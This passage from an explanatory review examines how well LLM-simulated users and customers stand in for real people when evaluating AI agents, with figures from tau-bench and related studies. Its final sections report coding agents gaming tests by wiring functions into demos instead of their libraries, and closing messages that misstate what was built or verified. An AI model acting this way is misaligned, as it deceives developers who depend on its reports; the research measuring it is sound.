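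The index also combines measures that matter to different people. On task outcomes alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people as closely as the groups of people matched one another, yet its index was only 60.3. A company that only wants to know how often its agent will succeed might reasonably choose Claude over DeepSeek-V3.1. A designer looking for the points where customers get confused would care more about the conversations. One of the eight style measures is how often a message contains a dash, which is of little use to either.

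### Politeness, detail and reactions to errors

People wrote much shorter messages than GPT-4o. 29.0% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People also tended to give information only when the agent asked for it. One person returning an air purifier typed just a name and postcode, wasn't sure which order it was in, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number, asked for the refund through PayPal, and finished in three turns.

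In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right trip, but it also told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had said was for a different journey. If an agent often made this mistake, its developers would hear complaints from people but very few from GPT-4o.

GPT-4o changed its request or approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. Simulators also generally used less accusatory language. Zhou and colleagues counted these reactions by searching all messages, not just those that followed an error, for words such as "instead" and "useless". The counts therefore describe how customers talked in general. The wrong-booking example is better evidence of how they respond to mistakes, but it is only one case.

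Some differences did not make the agent's job easier. For example, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear.

### What counts as success

After each conversation, participants rated the agent. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations, and it rated the experience too favorably. Its ratings of how human-like the agent was were 1.11 points higher than participants' ratings, which is over half the range of a three-option question. Its ratings of willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher, on a five-option question. But it rated task success slightly lower than participants did, by 0.15 points.

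The automatic check disagreed with people much more. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They therefore considered at most 67% of the passes fully successful, slightly below the 70.6% for the fails, so an agent's result on the check was almost useless for predicting whether its customer thought it had succeeded.

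Some of this disagreement is expected, because an agent that correctly refuses a request that the policy forbids can leave the customer without what they came for. The survey had a separate answer for clearly explained refusals, and 81% of the conversations with that answer passed the check.

Customers can also be satisfied with the wrong outcome. Someone who wanted a refund to a gift card may not notice that the agent sent it to a credit card, just as one participant in the PGP 5.0 test seemed to think that the program had encrypted his message invisibly. The database check catches such errors, but it can't detect whether an agent was exhausting to deal with. To know whether its agent is fit for use, a team needs both the check and the customers' opinions.

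### Errors that cancel out

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had compared people with simulated customers two months earlier, using only the shop tasks and GPT-4o as the agent. They first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent passed 67.0% of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of nearly 9 points. A company that updated its simulator between two tests could easily mistake this for an improvement in its product.

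To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of these tasks.

The main measure was *calibration error*, the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people at each level of difficulty:

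calibration error = sum over levels of (share of human conversations at that level × gap in success rates)

The agent never passed the hardest tasks with simulated customers, but passed them 30.8% of the time with Americans. Tasks that it passed 60% of the time with simulated customers, it passed 39.0% of the time with Americans. The gaps are 30.8 and 21.0 points, so if people did equal numbers of tasks at these two levels, the calibration error for the pair is their average, 25.9 points. Across all six levels, it was 15.1 points.

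The overall success rates were much closer, at 50% with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans, because the simulator's errors partly cancelled out. It made hard tasks look harder than they were and moderately hard tasks look easier. A team that compared only the overall rates would have thought the simulator fairly accurate.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8^5), so the agent may have been able to pass a few of the tasks it "never" passed with simulated customers. Running fresh simulations of the chosen tasks would have shown how many. Chance explains the overestimate on middling tasks less easily, because luck could have raised or lowered the pass rates on those tasks.

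### Which customers the simulator resembles

Seshadri and colleagues also compared groups of customers. In the United States, they recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). In the other countries, they recruited only people aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
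| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The 11-point difference in success between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 of the AAVE speakers were that old. The differences between countries were not significant.

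The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. The study can't show whether dialect itself caused the difference, because the two groups also differed in race and perhaps in other ways.

The calibration errors partly repeat the same finding, because Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with one set of simulated results. That set averaged 50%, and no single set could match both a group with a success rate of 50.6% and one with 39.4%. This is still a serious weakness of the simulation, because a company that tested its agent only on the standard simulated customer would not learn that the agent served some customers much worse than others.

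The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to decide who had caused each failure. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. They blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively.

These numbers matter more for usability than the success rates. A customer who misunderstands a question or leaves out part of a request has made a use error, and a better agent might have prevented it. A team that studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's own mistakes.

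### How the two studies fit together

Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators made the agent look better than it was, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Seshadri and colleagues used equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty level, but the full set of shop tasks is easier, since GPT-4o passed 67.8% of them with another copy of GPT-4o as the customer. Simulated customers overestimated success on the easiest tasks in every group of participants aged 18 to 34, so using the full set would have given more weight to the overestimates and less to the underestimates.

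Both studies found that simulated customers are more polite than people. Seshadri and colleagues found polite words in 39.2% of simulated customers' messages and about 20% of people's. The results on length differ, as simulated customers in the earlier study wrote only slightly longer messages than people and took about as many turns. The studies also used different agents, and an agent's questions affect how much a customer has to say.

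Zhou and colleagues may have underestimated the gap. They used GPT-5 to screen out participants who had played their roles badly, but in a check it rejected 6 of 40 conversations that one researcher had judged acceptable. If some of the rejected participants were simply confused, the screening removed the kind of customer that simulators are worst at imitating.

### Faulty tasks

Some of τ-bench's tasks are poor tests of any agent because the correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, or about 26 of the 165.

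The successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), rewrote the instructions and divided the automatic check into several kinds, but some faults remain. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 23 tasks in the newer version on which an agent that does nothing still earns full marks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancelled two flight bookings and asked what the others cost. The agent correctly answered $708 but failed because the check required $1,628, which included bookings the customer had asked to cancel.

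Faulty tasks affect both people and simulators, so they don't invalidate the comparison. But they make the success rates less meaningful, and they may explain why some conversations failed the check but satisfied the customer.

### Customers with something to lose

The participants in both studies were role-playing. The researchers gave them their goals, and they lost no money if the agent made a mistake. Real customers can also lose interest.

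*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model read the messages so far and wrote the customer's next one. Another model then judged how close to buying the real and simulated customers each seemed.

The simulations of customers who eventually paid were accurate on average, but simulated non-buyers showed too much interest. They resisted the sale in 13.5% of their messages, compared with 25.1% for real non-buyers, and considered a purchase in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%. Real non-buyers often said they were busy and then stopped replying, whereas simulated ones asked about the price.

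Claude and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both showed this pattern. The pattern suggests the studies with role-players missed part of the problem, because a participant who has agreed to return a water bottle will rarely decide it isn't worth the effort. However, the evidence comes from one company, and choosing a matchmaker is very different from returning a bottle.

Simulated customers' messages also differ in style from those of real customers. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) used chats from a telecommunications company's technical support service. They trained a program to tell real customers' messages from GPT-4o-mini's, and it was right 93% of the time.

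### Newer models argue more, for different reasons

Both τ-bench studies used models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared more recent simulators with 483 of the human conversations from the Sim2Real study, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. With no added persona, the agent's success rate differed from that figure by 9 points when GPT-5.4 Mini simulated the user and by 21 points when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did. Newer simulators can therefore still be inaccurate, and the size of the error depends heavily on the model.

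However, the complaint that simulated users are too agreeable may be out of date. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real conversations in which ChatGPT had clearly disagreed or agreed with something the user said. Several newer models then wrote the user's next message, and another model judged whether each message pushed back.

| | Pushed back after disagreement | Pushed back after agreement |
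|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

(Huang tested the Claude models on only about 200 of the conversations, where real users behaved almost the same as in the full set.)

Four of the five models pushed back on the assistant more than people did. GPT-6 Luna, the main model in the study, responded to whether the assistant was right, and pushed back just as often when the assistant agreed with it as when it didn't. When the assistant endorsed a user's mistaken claim, real users pushed back 12.2% of the time and Luna 58.1%. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it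 was wrong.

This is another example of the curse of knowledge, in a much newer model. Customers who misunderstand a product are the most important ones to observe in a usability test, but a simulated customer who corrects the misunderstanding can't show what it would have led to. Huang's results are also consistent with Chen's, even though one found too much resistance and the other too little, because simulated users readily dispute facts but rarely lose interest and leave.

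### Comparing agents with simulated customers

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers keep using simulated customers, which are fast and repeatable, to compare many agents. People should then do a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard ones, and developers should report whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues add that developers should use several simulators and, if possible, check the results against a diverse group of people.

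A simulator can be useful for broad comparison even if it gets every agent's success rate wrong, because it may still rank the agents correctly. If it adds 10 points to each rate, the best agent still comes first. But the error may differ between agents. If one agent is good at getting information out of terse customers and another is not, a simulated customer who volunteers everything would hide the difference.

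In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) took 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps, games and designs, and had six simulators repeat them with nine agents. They then compared each simulator's ranking of the agents with one based on real users' reactions. The best simulator, which ran on GPT-5-mini, had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.67, meaning it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as the ranking based on real users.

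A simulator running on Claude Sonnet 5 matched real users' overall patterns of behaviour most closely, but it ordered only about 26 of the pairs correctly. As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, resembling people did not guarantee the right result. The reference ranking is also imperfect, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted the real users' reactions.

These figures support using simulated customers to discard clearly weaker agents, but not to choose between agents of similar quality, where the ranking is most likely to be wrong.

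Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also planted ten faults in simulated users, for example by telling them to approve broken work or favour a particular agent. They then checked whether the altered users scored lower on existing measures. The behavioural index from the Sim2Real study detected none of the faults. That index was designed for customer service, and the measures that detected all ten came from the researchers who chose the faults. Still, a good score on the index is weak evidence that a simulated customer will notice bad work.

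Simulated users also approved bad work that had no planted fault. In one session, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the image files, while another only wrote prompts for making them with a different tool. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

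## Can prompting or training make simulated users more human?

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from a stage of training that teaches it to be helpful, clear and correct. Real users are often vague, give information late and leave when they lose interest. Some developers therefore think that simulated users seem unrealistic because the underlying models were trained as assistants, and that training a model as a user would fix this. Others expect less of this approach. Zhou and colleagues, who compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people, warn that making some behaviours more human can make others less so.

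### A prompt written from the findings

The easiest remedy to try is a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues knew how simulated customers differed from people, so they told GPT-5-mini to correct those differences by revealing information gradually, varying its tone, expressing uncertainty, asking clarifying questions, pushing back, and showing frustration after errors. GPT-5-mini then played the customer in 50 τ-bench tasks, once with this persona prompt and once with the standard one.

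| | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words that come in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing the request or approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
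| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Overall index of similarity to people | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

GPT-5-mini became less polite and held back more information, as people do. But it also became twice as uncertain as people, and it expressed less emotion even though it was told to show more. Most seriously, the calibration error grew from 18 points to 29, so the prompt made the simulation worse at predicting how often the agent would succeed with people.

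The fall in the index means less, because much of it came from the score for reactions to errors, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1 and depends on things customers rarely do. If each customer sent about ten messages, emotional messages fell by three in the whole experiment, from 1.3% to 0.7%, yet this cut the similarity on that measure from 100 to 70. Zhou and colleagues call the experiment small and don't conclude that prompting can never close the gap.

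### Profiles of real people

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) had more success by describing particular people. It collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. In each conversation, a person worked with one assistant on a maths problem or a document, then rated it out of 10. GPT-4o read each conversation and wrote a profile of the person, covering what they understood or wanted, how they wrote and how they dealt with the assistant. It then played that person in a new conversation, and GPT-4o also rated how well the assistant did.

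The researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups of conversations, such as one assistant's conversations about the hardest maths problems, and compared the simulated averages with the human ones. Profiles raised the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. In maths, they also cut the average simulated message from 90 words to 24, closer to the human average of 16. A simulated maths conversation cost $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a human one.

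Adding more detail to the user's profile didn't always help. For maths, the best profile described only how the person interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification. GPT-4o followed these interaction habits less closely when the profile also covered other things. Describing only the person's writing style made little difference.

The gains are surprising, because detailed descriptions of users made no significant difference in the UXtweak researchers' studies of preferences and first clicks. One possible reason for the gains is that each profile came from the same conversation the simulation was meant to match. Someone with a poor tutor will ask for more clarification, and GPT-4o may record this as a habit of the person. A simulated user with that habit would then make the same tutor look poor again. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information in the profiles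 about the assistant's quality. The researchers could check this by using a profile from a person's conversation with one assistant to predict that person's rating of another.

### Students who know too much

Education researchers have tested more directly whether a capable model can imitate someone who knows less, because exam records show which questions real students get wrong. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difficulty of doing this the "competence paradox".

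In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) told more than 20 models to answer exam questions as weak students. This typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 answered 92.4% of the maths questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, correctly as itself and 91.4% as a weak student. In reading and writing, it scored slightly higher as a weak student, at 97.8% compared with 97.6%. The prompts contained little description of weak students and no examples of their mistakes, so better prompts might have had more effect.

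The same models also estimated how hard each question would be for students. GPT-5's estimates had an average correlation of only 0.34 with the real difficulties. Averaging its estimates across different student prompts raised this to 0.47, but Li and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging out noise, not to successful imitation.

Staying ignorant is harder still in a conversation. For example, a simulated eight-year-old might always take the smaller digit from the larger, and so think that 52 − 38 is 26. But when a teacher asks how she got that, she might explain that she should have borrowed a ten. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied such slips in 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils. They chose conversations in which annotators had found at least one reply that didn't fit the pupil's assigned knowledge. In the two scenarios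 that used GPT-5.3-chat, most of the faulty replies revealed knowledge the pupil shouldn't have had. Less often, the pupil noticed a misconception she was supposed to keep.

Xu and colleagues then recreated some of the moments at which GPT-5.3-chat had been too competent. In the subtraction lessons, it was too competent again 62% of the time when it saw only the teacher's last question, and 88% of the time when the researchers replayed the whole conversation. The researchers picked moments that had already caused trouble, so these figures don't show how often simulated pupils make this mistake in general. More capable models mostly made it less often. But GPT-5.5 made it slightly more often in conversation when it reasoned at length than when it didn't reason, so longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem.

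Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They had openly available models simulate whole classes of pupils, at four levels of ability, answering 631 maths questions from a US national assessment. The share of simulated pupils who got a question right correlated with the real share at up to 0.75 for grade 4 (ages 9 and 10), 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. Asking models directly how many pupils would succeed worked poorly.

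In the walkthrough study of phone apps, by contrast, models were better at predicting confusion than at acting it out. This may be because GPT-4 made almost no mistakes in the apps, while some of the models in the maths study couldn't solve all the problems. Google's Gemma models simulated students better than Llama and Qwen models that were stronger at maths. But being weaker at maths wasn't enough to make a model a good simulator. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B solved 83% and 81% of the questions when they answered as themselves, but their simulated grade 8 classes had correlations of 0.72 and 0.44. Even a high correlation means only that the questions came out in roughly the right order of difficulty, so the simulated class as a whole could still be far too good.

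A usability team could try a weaker model too, but that model might also be worse at operating a browser and so fail for reasons unrelated to the design. A more selective approach is to remove only the knowledge that users lack. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, towards plausible wrong answers to questions about the programming language Python. Its accuracy on other questions about the same concepts fell from about 85% to below 50% at the strongest settings, a much larger effect than any prompt had in the study by Li and colleagues. But low accuracy doesn't establish that the model makes the same mistakes as beginners, and a team would have to know what its users don't know before it could remove that knowledge from a model.

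### Learning to write the user's messages

UserLM is the clearest attempt to train a model as a user from the start. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained it to write the people's messages in about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT.

1. GPT-4o reads a conversation and summarises what the user wanted, without the details. If the summary contained everything, the trained model would only have to repeat it.
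2. The model sees the summary and learns to predict the user's first message.
3. For each later message, it sees the summary and the conversation so far, and learns to predict what the user wrote next.
4. After the assistant's last reply, it learns to produce a marker that ends the conversation.

The researchers built their simulated users from versions of Meta's Llama that had not yet been trained as assistants. Simulated users built from the assistant versions were worse at predicting what real users wrote, and the larger assistant was a worse starting point than the smaller one. This is good evidence that assistant training makes it harder to train a model to simulate users.

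| | People | GPT-4o acting as a user | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of human authorship, according to an AI detector | 90% | 3% | 80% |
| Accuracy in ending conversations where people did (F1, out of 100) | – | 1 | 64 |
| Stays in the user's role | – | 39% | 94% |
| Sticks to the original request | – | 71% | 95% |

One test checks whether a simulated user stays in its role. The user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually tried to answer the question it was supposed to be asking. The ability to end a conversation also matters, because without it simulated customers rarely lose interest and leave.

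Naous and colleagues then had UserLM play the user while GPT-4o helped with 65 maths and programming tasks. The assistant scored 57.4%, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. They consider the lower score a more realistic estimate, but no people did these tasks, so nobody knows which score is closer to what the assistant would get with real users. UserLM also gave the assistant less of the information it needed and often added its own requirements, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users do both, but perhaps less often.

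### Learning what the user thinks

A model that imitates people's messages may learn their style but miss their opinions. To avoid this, *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe a user's state of mind before writing anything. The description covers the user's beliefs, goals, emotions, values, stance and manner of communicating.

In training, the model sees something a real person responded to, such as a news report, and makes several guesses about one aspect of that person's state. GPT-5-mini scores the guesses by comparing them with what the person wrote, and training makes high-scoring guesses more likely. The model is also scored on its complete responses. Given a new report, it reasons about the person's state and then writes a response that fits that state.

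In tests on news comments, book reviews, emails and other writing by real people, HumanLM beat the best alternative on each collection by an average of 16.3%, but its average score for agreement with the real responses was only 13.2 out of 100. Models trained purely to imitate did worst. They matched people's tone but frequently expressed the opposite opinion. UserLM also learned by imitation, so it may have the same weakness. On conversations with AI assistants, it scored 2.5 and HumanLM scored 6.1.

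In a separate experiment, 111 people each responded to a Reddit post and then compared their response with three simulated ones. 41% said HumanLM's was the closest, compared with 31% for the model it was built from and 33% expected by chance. The improvement is modest, and the experiment tested opinions about other people's lives, not the use of a product.

### Why the trained users made poor customers

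Zhou and colleagues included both systems among their 31 simulated customers, and both did worse than ordinary assistants.

| | Overall index | How much information they give, and when | Reactions to errors | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People compared with one another | 92.7 | 97.9 | 93.5 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 84.4 | 72.4 | 0.096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5 | 70.9 | 74.8 | 0.125 |
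| UserLM-8B | 62.0 | 50.8 | 80.0 | 0.140 |
| HumanLike-7B | 59.8 | 55.0 | 65.9 | 0.220 |
| HumanLM (the version trained on opinions) | 46.9 | 19.5 | 50.7 | 0.192 |

UserLM's reactions to errors were closer to people's than GPT-4o's were. But it put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details into each message as people did, and it sounded certain ten times as often. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, although it had stayed in the user's role 94% of the time in its developers' test.

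Zhou and colleagues attribute the trained models' low scores to a limited ability to follow complicated role-playing instructions. Their small size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B is no larger and scored 69.5. HumanLike-7B, which is that same model trained further to sound human, scored about 10 points lower. Perhaps this kind of training weakens a model's ability to follow instructions. The tasks were also unlike anything in UserLM's training. It was trained to invent the details behind a vague goal, while a τ-bench customer has a specific name, orders and list of conditions.

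The agent succeeded less often with all the specially trained simulated customers than with people. Naous and colleagues had treated a similar drop as a sign of realism, but Zhou and colleagues treat this one as a sign that the simulation failed. The human results on τ-bench favour Zhou and colleagues' interpretation, since GPT-4o's calibration error was smaller than that of any of the three trained models in the table. Training could still help, because none of these models had been trained on customer service conversations with detailed instructions, and one that had might do much better.

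### Training an agent to judge interfaces

Gao and colleagues trained agents to judge whether a website is usable, without requiring them to behave like its users. Real websites don't come with a complete list of their faults, so the researchers made websites with known ones. A coding agent built 879 working imitations of 137 popular sites. It then damaged copies of 388 of them, breaking one of eight design rules in each, such as that actions should be reversible or that the site should give feedback. Three of the researchers inspected a sample without knowing which sites were damaged, and in 75% of cases all three judged the damaged version less usable.

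The agent explores a site for up to 50 actions and gives it a score from 0 to 100. Nobody knows the correct score, so the training only requires the original to beat its damaged copy by a fixed margin, m. If the agent's average scores for the two are too close, the researchers move them apart around their midpoint:

target for the original = midpoint + m/2

target for the damaged copy = midpoint − m/2

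With a margin of 20, for example, scores of 62 and 58 would become targets of 70 and 50. The agent makes up to 24 attempts at each site. The researchers discard attempts in which it explored badly and train it to imitate the remaining attempt that came closest to the target.

They also asked 17 people with a background in design to compare pairs of undamaged imitations and pick the more usable one. The participants made 510 judgments, averaging 55 seconds each. They often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.308 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so an agent has little consistent opinion to learn from.

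Training improved the best agent's performance on imitations of 30 websites it had not seen before. Its AUC, which measures how well its scores separated better sites from worse ones and is 1 for perfect separation, rose from about 0.38 to 0.63 for damaged sites. For the designers' choices it reached 0.61. But the same coding agent had built all these sites. On real websites, training hardly improved the best agent's complaints. A valid complaint scored 1 point, a complaint about a difficulty that only the agent would have scored half a point, and an invented complaint scored 0. The average rose from 0.44 to 0.62 on ten imitations, but only from 0.37 to 0.39 on the ten real sites.

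On Craigslist, the agent pressed "prev" to get back to its search results and landed on another advertisement for a phone. It reported that the navigation might be unreliable. A person could easily make the same mistake, so this may be a useful finding. But the agent could not have learned whether people do, because its human training data recorded designers' preferences between sites, not where users got lost.

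### Keeping some human data back

Human data can improve a simulated user or test it, but the same data can't do both. Suppose six participants in a usability test overlook a grey "Save" link, and the team tells its simulated user to ignore grey links. The simulated user will overlook the link too, but only because the prompt told it to, so the match gives no reason to trust it on the next product.

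The same thing can happen when nobody writes the answer into the prompt. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each of which would reproduce 60% of people's failure points in the long run. The team scores them all on the same 25 failure points and keeps the best. If the prompts succeed and fail independently, luck alone will typically raise the best prompt's score to about 78%. On 25 new failure points, that prompt would score about 60%.

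For this reason, Zhou and colleagues did not use their 451 participants' conversations for any training. They recommend improving a simulator with one set of conversations and testing it with different users and tasks. Their own persona prompt didn't meet this standard, because they based it on what they had learned from the same benchmark. Reusing data normally makes a simulator look better than it is, which makes the prompt's poor result more discouraging.

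A team's claims also depend on which data it holds out of training. Naous and colleagues put each person's conversations entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, so their results apply to new people. Wu and colleagues mostly divided their data by date, which tests responses to new posts, but often from people already in the training data. They also used different models as judges in training and testing, since a simulator can learn to score well with one particular judge. *StudentSim* (2026) trains a simulator on some of a learner's records and tests it on others from the same learner, so a good score is weak evidence about how well it would simulate anyone else. Gao and colleagues held out whole websites, which is closest to what a product team needs.

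A team with only a few human sessions can tune its simulated user on an old product. For the new product, the team can write down the simulation's predicted problems, then watch people use the product and compare. If the team then changes the prompt based on those sessions, it has used them for tuning and needs new participants for the next check.

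## Do agents test their own products by using them, and do they find the defects?

Rajasekaran's evaluator clicked through each finished application because he had told it to. An agent working alone has to decide whether to try its product as a user would, and then notice any defects. A better instruction might be enough to get it to try the product, but noticing defects also takes judgment about how the product should behave.

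### Rebuilding a data table

In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied how agents check their work when nobody chooses the checks for them. They asked GitHub's coding agent Copilot, running on either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table whose rows users can sort and select, and whose columns they can resize. The original used React, a toolkit for building web interfaces, and the new version had to use a different one, Angular. The agents had the original's code, so they could look up exactly how the table should behave.

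The instructions required them to deliver their work as a library of reusable parts, "*not* as monolithic demos". The users of this product are therefore developers, who would put the parts into their own applications. To try it as a developer would, an agent would have to import the library into a small application and operate the table in a browser.

The researchers' 222 automated tests similarly compared the table's behaviour in a browser with the original's. Each agent did the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total.

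- **No tests.** The instructions told the agent to build and test its components, and to stop when it believed the work was complete and correct.
- **Tests with a warning.** The agent could run the 222 tests and see their names and results, but not their code. The instructions told it to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests without the warning.** The instructions told the agent to verify its work with the tests, and to stop once they passed and it had covered what the task required.

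| Condition | Agent | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Runs with library functions missing or unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
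| Tests without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that failed between 33 and 74 of them. They had relied on unit tests, which did not exercise the table's interactive behaviour. Only one agent in the six runs considered a fuller test in a browser. That agent, running on Claude, had seen the page display correctly and decided that "the unit tests cover the logic". Its library failed 33 tests, the fewest of the six.

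Ma and colleagues conclude that no agent in this condition tried its library as a user would, and they report that none of the six delivered a demo application. But one Claude run's closing message describes a demo that uses sorting and selection, so at least one agent may have tried its library slightly more than they report.

### High scores from unused libraries

With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The other, a GPT-5.5 run that never used the tests, finished in about nine minutes and scored 161.

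An agent could also get a high score even if its library couldn't sort anything. The tests needed an application to display the table, so they ran on a demo that each agent built, and the agent could write the code for sorting rows directly into that demo.

To detect this, the researchers audited four functions in each run: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. They looked for each function's code in the library, then checked whether the demo used it. In 7 of the 12 runs with tests available, at least one function was missing from the library or unused by the demo. Of the 48 functions checked across those 12 runs, 8 were missing and 12 were unused.

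The researchers confirmed the audit by disabling code. In one GPT-5.5 run, they replaced the library's resizing code with code that did nothing. All 29 resizing tests still passed, so the demo must have been using its own copy. When they did the same to a Claude library that the audit had found in use, 12 of the 29 tests failed. The same method showed that none of the 12 unused functions affected the score.

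A developer who relied on the agents' closing messages would not have known about the defects. For example, one GPT-5.5 run reported that it had implemented reusable table parts, sorting, selection and resizing, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library.

The audit is less informative about the runs without tests. The researchers wrote the demos for those six libraries, so no function could count as unused. One of the Claude libraries also had no arrow-key navigation of its own, but the audit doesn't count this as missing.

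### How far the result goes

GPT-5.5 left functions missing or unused in five of six runs with tests available, and Claude did so in two of six. If the two agents were equally prone to this, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Copilot also gives each model its own default instructions and tools, so the difference may not come from the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models.

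Ma and colleagues say that the agents lack "validation self-awareness", their term for choosing a check that suits the product and carrying it out without being asked. They don't establish how common this lack is in other agents and tasks. The result is harder to interpret because, under the third condition, an agent that relied on the tests was partly following instructions. But the instructions always asked for a reusable library, and an agent that tried to use its library in a new application would have found that its functions were missing.

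The four Claude runs that scored 222 with all four functions in use are also a good result. Those agents had tested every behaviour on the list in a browser, which Claude did not do in the runs where it wasn't given the tests. But all four neglected two things that all three Claude runs without the tests did: writing their own tests and including the file that Angular developers use to package a library.

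### Agents usually check something

Studies of other kinds of programming suggest that agents usually check their work, but often in ways that miss the failure. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed attempts. The agent ran tests in 99.7% of them. In 61.3%, its last tests passed and it then claimed success. In at least 43, a test that failed in grading had already failed in the agent's own output.

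Those figures come only from failed attempts, so they can't show how reliable a passing test is in general. *FeatureArc* (2026) gives a better idea, because it had agents add features to a program in stages and ran hidden tests after each one. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the hidden tests passed only 52.7% of the time. This fell to 24.5% if the agent had failed the previous stage, because agents rarely noticed their earlier errors and kept building on them.

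An agent may also be unable to try its product. In *GameSWE* (2026), agents changed the code of games they could not run, so they relied on methods such as checking syntax and building imitations of the game from their own assumptions. Of 617 unsuccessful attempts, 427 failed only when the researchers loaded the work into the real game. In at least 191, the agent said in its final message that its checks had passed or that it had verified the work.

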